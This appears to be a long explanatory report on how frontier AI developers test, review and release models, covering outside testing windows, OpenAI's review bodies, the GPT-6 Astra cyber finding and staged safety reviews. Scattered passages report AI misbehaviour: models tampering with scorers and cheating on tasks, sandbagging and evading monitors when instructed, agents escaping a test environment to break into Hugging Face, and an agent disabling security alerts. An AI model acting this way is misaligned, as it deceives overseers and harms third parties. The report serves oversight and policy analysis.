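| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR, first checkpoint on 4 November | 4 November to preliminary findings on 14 November | 9 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI, version not stated | 8 days from 13 November | 6 | miclchen |
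| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI, version not stated | 3 working days | 3 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio, two pre-release checkpoints | 2 to 9 April | 6 | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | METR, final checkpoint and "railfree" version | Not stated | Unknown | METR |

These rows are not a representative sample of the industry. Many models had outside tests whose length nobody published, and Google DeepMind gave the length for Gemini 1.5 Pro only as "a number of weeks". The published times could skew long or short, because a company may be more willing to publish a long testing period and an evaluator may mention a short one to explain a weak result.

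METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from under a week for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to about two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the table doesn't show a steady decline in testing time. The last of the three Claude rows has the shortest window of all. The models also differed in how much new testing they needed. OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model and performed below o1 on most of its tests for severe risks, which might justify a shorter testing period.

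Testers who run short of time can underestimate a model, as METR's work on o1-preview shows. With METR's basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than existing public models. After METR adapted the scaffold, the model performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so another week of work might have raised the score again. METR said it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's capabilities in the time it had.

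More information from the developer can make up for some of the missing time. OpenAI shared some of its own GPT-4.5 results with METR, with context for interpreting them, so METR could check whether its quick experiments agreed. For GPT-5, METR sent OpenAI a checklist of questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains the reasons for the checklist. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its scores and monitoring results were not misleading. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that greater access and better evaluation science made the evaluation more meaningful than those of past models.

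Even a well-equipped tester sees only part of the risk. The US and UK government institutes that tested o1 in late 2024 called their findings a partial assessment of the model's capabilities at one point in time (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

### Six days before GPT-5

METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on Thursday 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on Friday 1 August. OpenAI released the model on Thursday 7 August. If the results arrived late that Friday, OpenAI's staff had three full working days before launch day.

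They could have used that time to tighten a filter, hold back a feature, restrict who could use the model, or add monitoring. They could also have postponed the launch. OpenAI's repairs to the ChatGPT connectors before the same release show that engineers can change the software around a model at a late stage.

Changing the model itself would have been much harder. Further training produces a new checkpoint, and METR's three weeks of results would have applied only to the old one. Staff would have had to repeat at least some of the tests, check that the fix had not damaged anything else, and ask outside testers to re-examine the model. A laboratory study to settle a doubtful biology result would not have fitted into six days. If METR had found a fault that required retraining, OpenAI would probably have had to choose between missing its launch date and releasing a model with a known fault.

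The dates don't show which option OpenAI would have chosen. Reviewing GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, one of the more worrying possibilities. METR may also have raised concerns informally before 1 August.

METR was one of many testers. More than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, tested several checkpoints over several weeks. Findings from an earlier checkpoint would have left more time for retraining than a final report.

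OpenAI also reduced its dependence on late results about biological risk. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for the High level anyway. An alarming biology score in the last week would have changed less, because those safeguards were already in place. A company can do this only if it has built the safeguards in advance, and doing so wouldn't help with misbehaviour that nobody had planned for.

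### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on Thursday 5 February, eight working days after the second checkpoint arrived. Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than these dates suggest.

Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed "would have taken a significant amount of time". This shows that a window of this length can be too short for a specialist to reach any conclusion, especially if new experiments are needed. Apollo's decision is not evidence either way about whether the model was safe.

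Apollo declined to run its existing tests and publish the scores with caveats, so nobody could read its brief work as a clean result. A launch document that mentions an outside test with no serious findings can sound reassuring even when the test was very limited. Still, some readers would have found scores with caveats more useful than nothing.

Anthropic launched the model without Apollo's view. It had its own tests and other outside evidence, including three working days of tests by UK AISI and a one-week window for CAISI. Four months earlier, Anthropic had also described the outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as done on "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround".

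### The Financial Times account

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to a same-day news summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Staff and outside groups had recently received only days for their assessments. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised the change as one from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted a current tester who called the approach reckless at a time when the company should be more cautious.

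The sources also complained about which models OpenAI tested. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for dangerous misuse, which could include fine-tuning a model on custom data to see how much more harmful it became. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that the company had done this only for older, less capable models. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the finished model.

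OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. It said no standard required fine-tuning tests, and that it followed best practices and described its methods openly.

OpenAI's own documents partly support the complaint. METR tested o3 and o4-mini for 15 days by the company's count, and it used earlier checkpoints. That is longer than the "less than a week" City AM reports for some testers, but far short of months. The evidence on checkpoints is mixed, because OpenAI gave its outside assessors, as a group, both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

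The system cards also give some indication of how far OpenAI used fine-tuning. The o1 card lists custom model training among the ways OpenAI tried to bring out dangerous abilities, which suggests that such work wasn't confined to the oldest models. The GPT-4.5 card from February 2025 mentions custom scaffolding and prompting but not custom training. The GPT-5 card from that August includes custom training again, describing extra post-training to create a "helpful-only" model. None of these cards establishes that OpenAI ran the specific fine-tuning tests the sources meant.

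The comparison with GPT-4 is not quite fair because the figures measure different things. The six months before that launch included work to adjust the model as well as test it, and the company started recruiting outside experts only in August 2022. Nobody has published how long each expert had access. Even so, the time probably did fall from months to days for some testers.

### Twenty business days

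Under an appendix to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), at least 20 business days of testing are "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Under AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations from the same year, completing the stages of an evaluation for a "substantially novel" system also often requires at least 20 business days.

Only METR's work on GPT-5 comes close to the benchmark of 20 working days. It took 17 weekdays from the first checkpoint to preliminary results. The period from the first checkpoint to the day before launch was 20 weekdays, but miclchen notes that it is unclear whether METR kept its access until then. SecureBio's window for GPT-5.5 covered six weekdays, and UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15% of the benchmark.

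Both texts leave room for exceptions. A minor update to a familiar model might need only a few days, particularly if the tester has working software from the last round. The company's own staff may also have had more time than the outside testers. OpenAI's framework provides for outside capability tests "when available and feasible", and its section on them sets no minimum length.

OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times was, in effect, that automation makes the length of the testing period matter less. This is clearly true for some kinds of testing. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours (measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With 10,000 such chips, that would take about three days. No group of human testers could try as many attacks in a month. If a company runs automated tests throughout training, much of the work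 is done before the final checkpoint exists.

Automation also works well for checking whether a new model has become worse in a known way. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent de-identified conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking and had the new model write a new final reply to each. Software then labelled the replies for content that OpenAI prohibits. OpenAI had used similar comparisons for GPT-5.4 Thinking, mainly to look for regressions, and would have investigated further if it had seen a larger decline in the most important categories.

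The argument is weaker when testers don't yet know what to look for. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI reused prompts from earlier red-teaming campaigns instead of asking people to attack the new model directly. On one set, GPT-4.5 gave acceptable replies to 51% of the prompts and o3-mini to 26%. OpenAI said this was expected, since red teamers had built the set by attacking o3-mini. GPT-4.5 might have done just as badly on attacks designed for it. Searching automatically for new attacks is better in this respect than replaying old ones, but testers still have to give the search a target and a way to recognise success.

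People also need time to understand strange results. METR found that o3 had tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts at one task, for example by changing the functions that timed its program. An unchecked automated scorer would have recorded these attempts as excellent results. METR had the same difficulty on a larger scale with GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. Faster computers produce more transcripts to examine. Other models can help read them, but somebody has to decide what counts as cheating.

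A developer's automation may do little to help outside testers. OpenAI can run its tests every night for months, while UK AISI or SecureBio has to connect its own software to an unfamiliar model, find out why some runs fail, and write a report within its access window. A company could provide a rough checkpoint weeks ahead so that testers could set up their software, then send the final one for the scored runs. METR received a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex software when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably saved it some setup work.

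OpenAI also kept testing GPT-5.6's safeguards during a limited preview, which it gave to some users before the broad launch. It planned to run automated attacks continuously after the general release, and to reproduce, fix and retest any reported jailbreak. A preview gives testers extra weeks while fewer people can misuse the model. But preview users can already misuse it, so this approach suits faults that OpenAI can repair before they do much damage. It is a poor substitute for earlier testing if a single successful attack could cause severe harm.

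## Reports and sign-off: who can approve, advise and overrule

When the tests are finished or the time for them runs out, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises on whether the model can launch, but it can't stop a launch by itself. Other large developers divide these powers differently, though senior insiders usually make the final decision there too.

### OpenAI's two reports

The Capabilities Report comes first. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the SAG can respond by finding that the model has crossed a capability threshold, finding that it hasn't, or asking for a deep dive if there isn't enough evidence to decide.

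If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. Staff first identify the plausible ways someone could cause severe harm with the model as OpenAI plans to release it. For each one, they choose a safeguard, a way to measure how well it works, and a level of performance it must reach. The report then estimates the residual risk.

For example, staff might rely on trained refusals to stop a criminal who asks for malware, and require that skilled red teamers take at least 40 hours (an invented figure) to find a wording that gets past the refusals. They might use a monitor to guard against an agent that breaks into a system on its own, and test the monitor by training a model to misbehave on purpose and counting how often the monitor detects the misbehavior. OpenAI lists both kinds of test as examples.

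Before 2025, OpenAI judged safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model. It now calls that approach flawed. A low score caused by refusals doesn't show how hard the refusals are to get past.

Once it has both reports, the SAG again has three options. If it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, it recommends deployment. If it isn't sure, it can ask for more tests of the safeguards. If it finds them inadequate, it can recommend stronger ones or different release conditions, such as limiting the model to vetted customers. It can also ask independent experts for their opinion of the evidence, and it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose.

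OpenAI asks the SAG to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is reasonable when two fixes would work equally well. It also asks the reviewers to consider the launch schedule, which many people in the company already defend.

### Who holds which powers

In the framework, "leadership" means the chief executive or someone they designate. Leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the SAG needs, so the SAG's advice to leadership could presumably differ from what most members think.

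OpenAI's leadership decides whether to launch a model and accepts any residual risk. It can also decide without the participation of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster".

A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before launch, but the chief executive has the final say on what is sufficient, so the rule limits leadership less than it seems to. If the SAG finds that the safeguards fall short and the chief executive disagrees, the launch could go ahead without anyone admitting to a breach.

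If leadership rejected the SAG's recommendation, there would be some internal record of the disagreement. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. For major launches, OpenAI also promises to publish information about its tests, their results and its reasons for deploying. It does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendation, so outsiders might never learn that leadership had rejected it.

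The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI said in a September 2024 update on its safety and security practices that the committee could delay a release until the company dealt with its concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware under which the committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.

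The committee has something close to a veto, but it can block a launch only if it hears about the disagreement beforehand. The 2025 framework doesn't require leadership to get the board's approval before a launch, or to tell the committee before acting against the SAG's advice. If the committee learns of the disagreement a week after launch, it can still order the model's withdrawal, but by then customers depend on the model and attackers have had a week to use it.

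European law gives another board a role. The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the formal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, oversee the most serious risks there. For models that the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers, OpenAI writes a Safety and Security Model Report, and every six months it decides whether the report on its most capable models needs an update. OpenAI refers readers who want to know who decides about a deployment to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that sets out the powers described above.

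### Whether a newer framework is in force

The version of the Preparedness Framework described here is dated 15 April 2025 and still appears to be the latest OpenAI has published. The company said it would review the framework at least once a year, but a review need not change it. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

Since then OpenAI has announced changes without publishing a replacement. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the current framework and needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" it. On 28 September it published early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*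 proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks) continues. The company was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

In November OpenAI described a process in which a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, and the board committee oversees them. If this wording covers launch decisions, it is looser than the 2025 text, which has the SAG review every deployment the framework covers. But "may" could simply reflect the new process's wider scope, since the SAG is unlikely to review every decision about training or staff use.

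Leadership would also decide on any new version of the framework. The SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which goes through the same procedure as its advice on a launch.

### Astra before the finding

As OpenAI's first model at Critical, GPT-6 Astra is the best public test of how the procedure works when a lot is at stake.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on tests from the previous few days and expert opinion, it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and encryption of the model's weights.

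OpenAI was already dealing with a separate emergency, in which agents running one of its cyber evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training, and held back its largest planned run for longer.

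Nobody had been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Any procedure that bases protections on an estimate of a model's ability has this weakness. If the estimate is too low, staff may leave out the monitoring that would have shown them their mistake.

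OpenAI responded by making monitoring depend less on such judgements. It now requires monitoring for all RL training and tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. From 7 August it also required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the monitored activity. As of 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems, with priority given to safety and alignment work.

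### The evidence for Critical

OpenAI announced the Critical finding on 1 September. Under the framework, a model qualifies as Critical if it can produce working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't know about) of all severity levels in "many" hardened critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

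The automated tests alone could not settle this. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated, because the model had probably seen old flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI then rebuilt the test with 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

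OpenAI's own security experts produced the more direct evidence by having Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

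An outside test gave a less clear result. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for offensive cyber ability, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks used zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

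Someone applying the definition strictly could have used Irregular's result to argue that Astra fell short. Success against one browser and one operating system isn't obviously success against "many" critical systems. OpenAI gave more weight to its experts' results and chose the higher classification, which was the cautious choice. The decision shows that much of a threshold finding is judgement, even after half a dozen benchmarks.

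### The case for releasing it

When OpenAI announced the Critical finding, it also said that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. The model began reaching customers two days later.

Part of the case was that Astra resists misuse better than its predecessor. It refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks for cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, so OpenAI also relies on classifiers, account monitoring and bans.

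It also relied on evidence that Astra stays within its instructions. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built tests in which a model faces a very hard hacking task and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. With its usual protections off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's staff, Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

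Even if a model passes all 100 tests, its true failure rate could still be close to 3%, at 95% confidence. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It also clarified how the test related to Astra's training. Both additions would have been more useful to readers on launch day.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without detection, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in its reasoning. These results matter because both of the SAG's reports depend on tests and monitors. Hidden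 ability is less of a concern for the Critical finding, because Astra showed its ability by breaking into a browser. It is more of a concern where Astra scored below a threshold, as it did on OpenAI's test of debugging for AI research.

OpenAI addressed some of the remaining risk by restricting access. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI released the model on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days. It gave the strongest cyber functions first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to approved defenders through Daybreak Blue.

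When asked to write an attack that proves a flaw is real, Astra completes 2.4% of the tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On authorised attempts to break into a system, the figures are 7.4% and 76.9%. Defenders do both kinds of work, and OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

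The SAG can recommend restricting access, among other changes, when it finds a planned release too risky. It is not public whether the SAG recommended this for Astra. OpenAI says an internal Safeguards Report informed the SAG's recommendation and leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. It published a summary of the report without details that could help attackers. OpenAI has not reported any disagreement between the SAG and leadership, so Astra doesn't show what happens when they disagree.

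### The halt that the 2025 text called for

If a model reached Critical, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework listed many measures for High but none for Critical, because OpenAI expected to update the text before any model reached that level.

OpenAI arguably followed the instruction. The halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and until 1 September the company had not confirmed this but could not rule it out. It spent those weeks strengthening its controls and announced the finding together with safeguards it considered sufficient, so on this reading the halt ended immediately.

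But OpenAI has treated other models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. If it had applied the same caution to the halt, all development of Astra would have stopped on 7 August until the company had set a standard. Instead, OpenAI paused the work that failed its new security rules and let the rest continue. The longest pauses also came from the Hugging Face break-in and would probably have happened even if Astra had been a weaker model.

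OpenAI's announcement of 1 September comes closest to the missing standard. It requires safeguards that robustly prevent attackers from using Astra to develop zero-day exploits for hardened critical systems or carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. It also requires safeguards that quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. OpenAI has not published the level of performance that would count as meeting these aims. The internal Safeguards Report should contain such levels, since the 2025 procedure calls for one per safeguard, but outsiders can't check Astra against them.

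The August posts give more detail on isolation and monitoring, and the system card describes the tests. None of OpenAI's three announcements between 7 August and 1 September explained how the company had applied the instruction to halt. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its highest cyber tier in almost the same words as Critical, but its list of tiers includes no requirement to halt at that level.

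OpenAI did slow down, and it says the security work brought great cost and delays to its research. But this was closer to a partial pause than to the halt described in its own text. The instruction to halt was also weaker than it looked in April 2025, because OpenAI itself would write the standard for starting again. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, made a similar complaint about the sections on safeguards. It found the new structure more sensible, but objected that OpenAI had not said how sure it needed to be that a safeguard worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

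### How other companies divide the decision

Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, staff wrote a report on what a model could do and, if necessary, another on its safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who oversees the policy, then decided whether to go ahead. The officer's listed duties included approving decisions on training and deployment, which suggests that the chief executive could not proceed alone.

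Before deploying a model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect some of Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. The launch did not need the trust's approval. The officer was also a company insider. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, took on the role in October 2024.

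In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to center on Risk Reports, which it publishes every few months with some redactions. In each report, the company assesses its models and protections together and argues for an overall level of risk. This lets readers see risks that build up across several releases, each of which looked like a small step. But a report may come out well before or after a particular launch, so the system card still has to include the evidence for that model.

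Google DeepMind gives more of the decision to councils. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level becomes generally available only after the appropriate governance body finds its safety case adequate. The company named three councils that might approve its plans for such a model, including the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council. On paper, this is stronger than the SAG's advice because the company needs a council's approval to launch. But the councils are also made up of insiders. In 2025, one of the company's co-founders led the AGI Safety Council, and its chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

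At Microsoft, the executives responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025, they receive a recommendation and test results from before and after safeguards were added. Staff have to argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Covering risks and benefits in the same document makes the tradeoff explicit. It also lets a product team argue that a large enough benefit justifies the risk.

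Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, research or product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other fields when needed. A leadership team then asks for more tests, demands more safeguards or approves the release. Meta said that until it had reduced the risk, it would not release a model it rated high-risk and would stop developing one it rated critical.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta may have changed these roles since early 2025, so the table gives the date of each text.

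| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (May 2025, with Risk Reports from 2026) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Microsoft (February 2025) | Meta (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the evidence | Staff who test the model and build safeguards | Staff who test the model and build safeguards | Staff who test the model and prepare its safety case | Staff who test the model and build safeguards | Research and product staff |
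| Who reviews it | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with comments from others | Internal councils | Governance executives or their delegates | Research or product teams, with other specialists as needed |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The appropriate council | Governance executives or their delegates | A leadership team |
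| Who can block a launch | Leadership, the board and its safety committee | Chief executive and, apparently, the Responsible Scaling Officer | The council, by rejecting the safety case | Governance executives | The leadership team |
| Who appoints the reviewers | Leadership | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| What the company publishes | System cards | System cards and Risk Reports | Model cards and some longer safety reports | Evaluation results and a risk level | Model cards and research papers |

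OpenAI is the most explicit of the five companies about who appoints the reviewers, and the arrangement it describes is not reassuring. The other four may have the same arrangement or a better one.

### How researchers scored the written frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The criteria fall into four areas: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. The governance criteria include whether a company has clear rules for deciding on a launch, people whose job is to challenge management, independent auditors, and a board committee that oversees risk.

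Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks.

These totals combine all four areas, so a company could have a weak review process and still score well by describing its tests thoroughly. The researchers graded what companies had written, so a company could score low despite having a strict reviewer it never mentions, or score high while ignoring its own rules. The percentages also depend on which criteria the researchers chose and how they weighted them.

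One of the most common gaps was that companies did not specify a level of ability at which they would pause development. OpenAI's instruction to halt at Critical seems intended to fill that gap. Astra showed that even a written halt may leave much undecided if the conditions for ending it are not specified.

### Advice or a veto

The main argument for keeping reviewers advisory is that one person, the chief executive, is clearly accountable if a model they approve causes harm. The chief executive can also order the work reviewers ask for, such as another month of engineering, and has to weigh it against the company's other needs.

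Requiring a group to agree before acting can also cause deadlock and delay good decisions, including decisions to make a model safer. If staff discover a dangerous flaw in a live model, OpenAI's chief executive can restrict the model without waiting for the SAG to meet, and the framework has a fast track for urgent cases. A veto over launches wouldn't have to interfere with this, because a company can require two approvals to release a model and only one to withdraw it.

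Reviewers with a veto might also block too much, because people will blame them if a model they approved does harm, but few will credit them if it does good. Caution can also do harm. The limits on Astra's cyber functions, for example, deprived some defenders of a tool that could have helped them find flaws before attackers did.

The argument for giving safety reviewers a veto is that the chief executive has incentives to launch. A launch brings in revenue and helps the company keep up with its competitors, while the harm from a bad launch may be unlikely and may fall mostly on other people. An executive with these incentives can sincerely come to believe that the safeguards are good enough. Reviewers who can only advise have to persuade the person who most wants to hear that the model is ready. A veto would require the executive to convince them before launching.

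A veto would also change what happens before the final meeting. A product team that knows the reviewers can block a release has more reason to bring them in months earlier and set aside time for fixes than a team that expects leadership to overrule their objections.

Giving OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) a veto would achieve little by itself, because leadership appoints the members and decides each year whether they stay. Leadership could decline to renew a reviewer who blocked a major launch, or fill the group with people who rarely object. The group would need safeguards, such as longer terms and appointment by the board's safety committee.

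A narrower change would address most worries about deadlock. The chief executive could keep the final decision whenever the SAG agrees or asks for nothing more. If leadership wanted to launch against the SAG's finding, the case would first go to the board's safety committee, with both sides' reasons in writing and a deadline of a few days. The committee can already stop a release, so OpenAI would only need to guarantee that the committee hears about the disagreement in time.

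## Carrying the checks into staff use and public service

Employees may have used a model for weeks before OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises on its public launch, and researchers will have run it with tools for even longer. A launch review comes too late to prevent harm in that period, so the staged process OpenAI described in November 2026 has one safety review before internal deployment and another before external deployment.

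These reviews cover the protections as well as the model. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. The answer can change when the same model is given more access. An agent that sometimes ignores instructions may do little damage in a sealed test environment, but with access to the company's code it could delete months of work.

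### Different protections at each stage

Training is still changing the model's behavior during research, so staff can't count on the model to behave well. OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that limit what a program can access. It trains frontier models without live internet access. Virtual machines separate each job from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the outside. Teams of the company's strongest models continually try to break out, which tests the barriers against attackers about as capable as the models inside.

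Employees couldn't do much work with a model that isolated, so for internal deployment OpenAI relaxes the isolation somewhat and relies more on the model's alignment, limits built into the surrounding systems, and live monitoring. According to IT之家, OpenAI focuses on models that get around security restrictions, take data out of the company, or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations.

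Some failures in staff use start when an agent misunderstands an instruction. OpenAI describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. To catch this with a test written in advance, someone would have had to imagine that request.

External deployment adds users the company hasn't vetted, some of whom will try to misuse the model. It also adds computers the company doesn't control. For example, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can work on a customer's own machine. Alignment and system-level controls matter even more at this stage.

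| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most | What the April 2025 framework required at High in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Closed environments without live internet | Sandboxes, network barriers and monitoring | Security controls |
| Internal deployment | The internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level controls and monitoring | Safeguards against a misaligned model, if the use is large-scale |
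| External deployment | Customers' computers, files and accounts | Alignment, system-level controls and monitoring | Safeguards against misuse |

All three stages depend on monitoring, so staff must also test how well monitors work on each new model. A model is easier to catch cheating if it writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. OpenAI measures this during training and again before deployment. A poor result should weaken the case for moving to the next stage even if the model has behaved well in every test, because staff would be less likely to notice if it began to misbehave.

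### Why review moved earlier

According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from their test environment and were working under reduced safeguards. Evaluators often reduce safeguards so that refusals don't hide a model's abilities. A test of dangerous ability may therefore combine a very capable model, weak refusals and powerful tools, which few employees or customers would ever get together.

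In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that models able to bypass its sandboxes or monitoring could compromise its ability to track and reduce every other risk. But for a model rated High in cybersecurity, the framework required safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so a review at the start of large-scale staff use would have come too late, and testing itself needed approval.

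After the incident, OpenAI stopped research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. According to Help Net Security, it then restored a narrower, more secure way to run code and assessed individual jobs before allowing them to resume. It also reduced standing privileges (permissions an account always holds) and removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

Even after these changes, a model in training used a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report.

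Two incidents at one company can't show how common such failures are. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute argues in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them.

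### Safety cases before a training run

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed safety cases for large training runs, an approach borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to the context in which people will use the system. If a safety case depends on the model running in a sealed network, staff have to write a new one before they give the model internet access.

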